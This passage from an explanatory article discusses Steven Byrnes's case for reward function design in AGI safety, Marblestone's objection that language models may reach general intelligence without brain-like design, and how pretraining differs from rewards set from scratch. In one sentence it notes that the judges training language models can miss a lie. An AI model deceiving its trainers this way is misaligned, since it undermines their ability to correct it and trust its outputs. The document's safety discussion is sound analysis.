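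A reader of Byrnes's essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubts that any single reward could be enough for a very capable system, and lists other things a designer can change, including pretraining, the environment and interpretability. Byrnes has pointed out that programmers can choose an AGI's "childhood" surroundings, but a system that keeps learning will later adapt to the real world, as grown children do after leaving home. He thinks this makes the reward function more important, because it stays with the system.

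### If language models are enough

Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that Byrnes's model "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety" if sufficiently large and sophisticated language models could reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, as many AI researchers believe. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not carry over to a superintelligence.

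In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) still holds that the learning algorithm centred on the cortex is different from language models and more powerful. In January he had argued that language models, unlike human societies, cannot really work things out beyond the range of human knowledge. That claim now looks too strong, because language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in at least one case by a route that specialists had overlooked. His example of founding a company and running it for years without human help is a different test, and success in mathematics does not show whether language models could pass it.

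Marblestone's concession is correct about the brain but too broad if it covers the whole design argument. Language models also have unlabelled concepts, and the judges that train them can also miss a lie. But Byrnes assumes a system that starts from scratch with a designer-made reward, whereas pretraining gives language models human habits before any reward selects among them. The commenter who described that process expects the descendants of language models to resemble brain-like systems in several ways, especially if they keep learning on their own, and thinks the resemblance will mostly make them harder to align.
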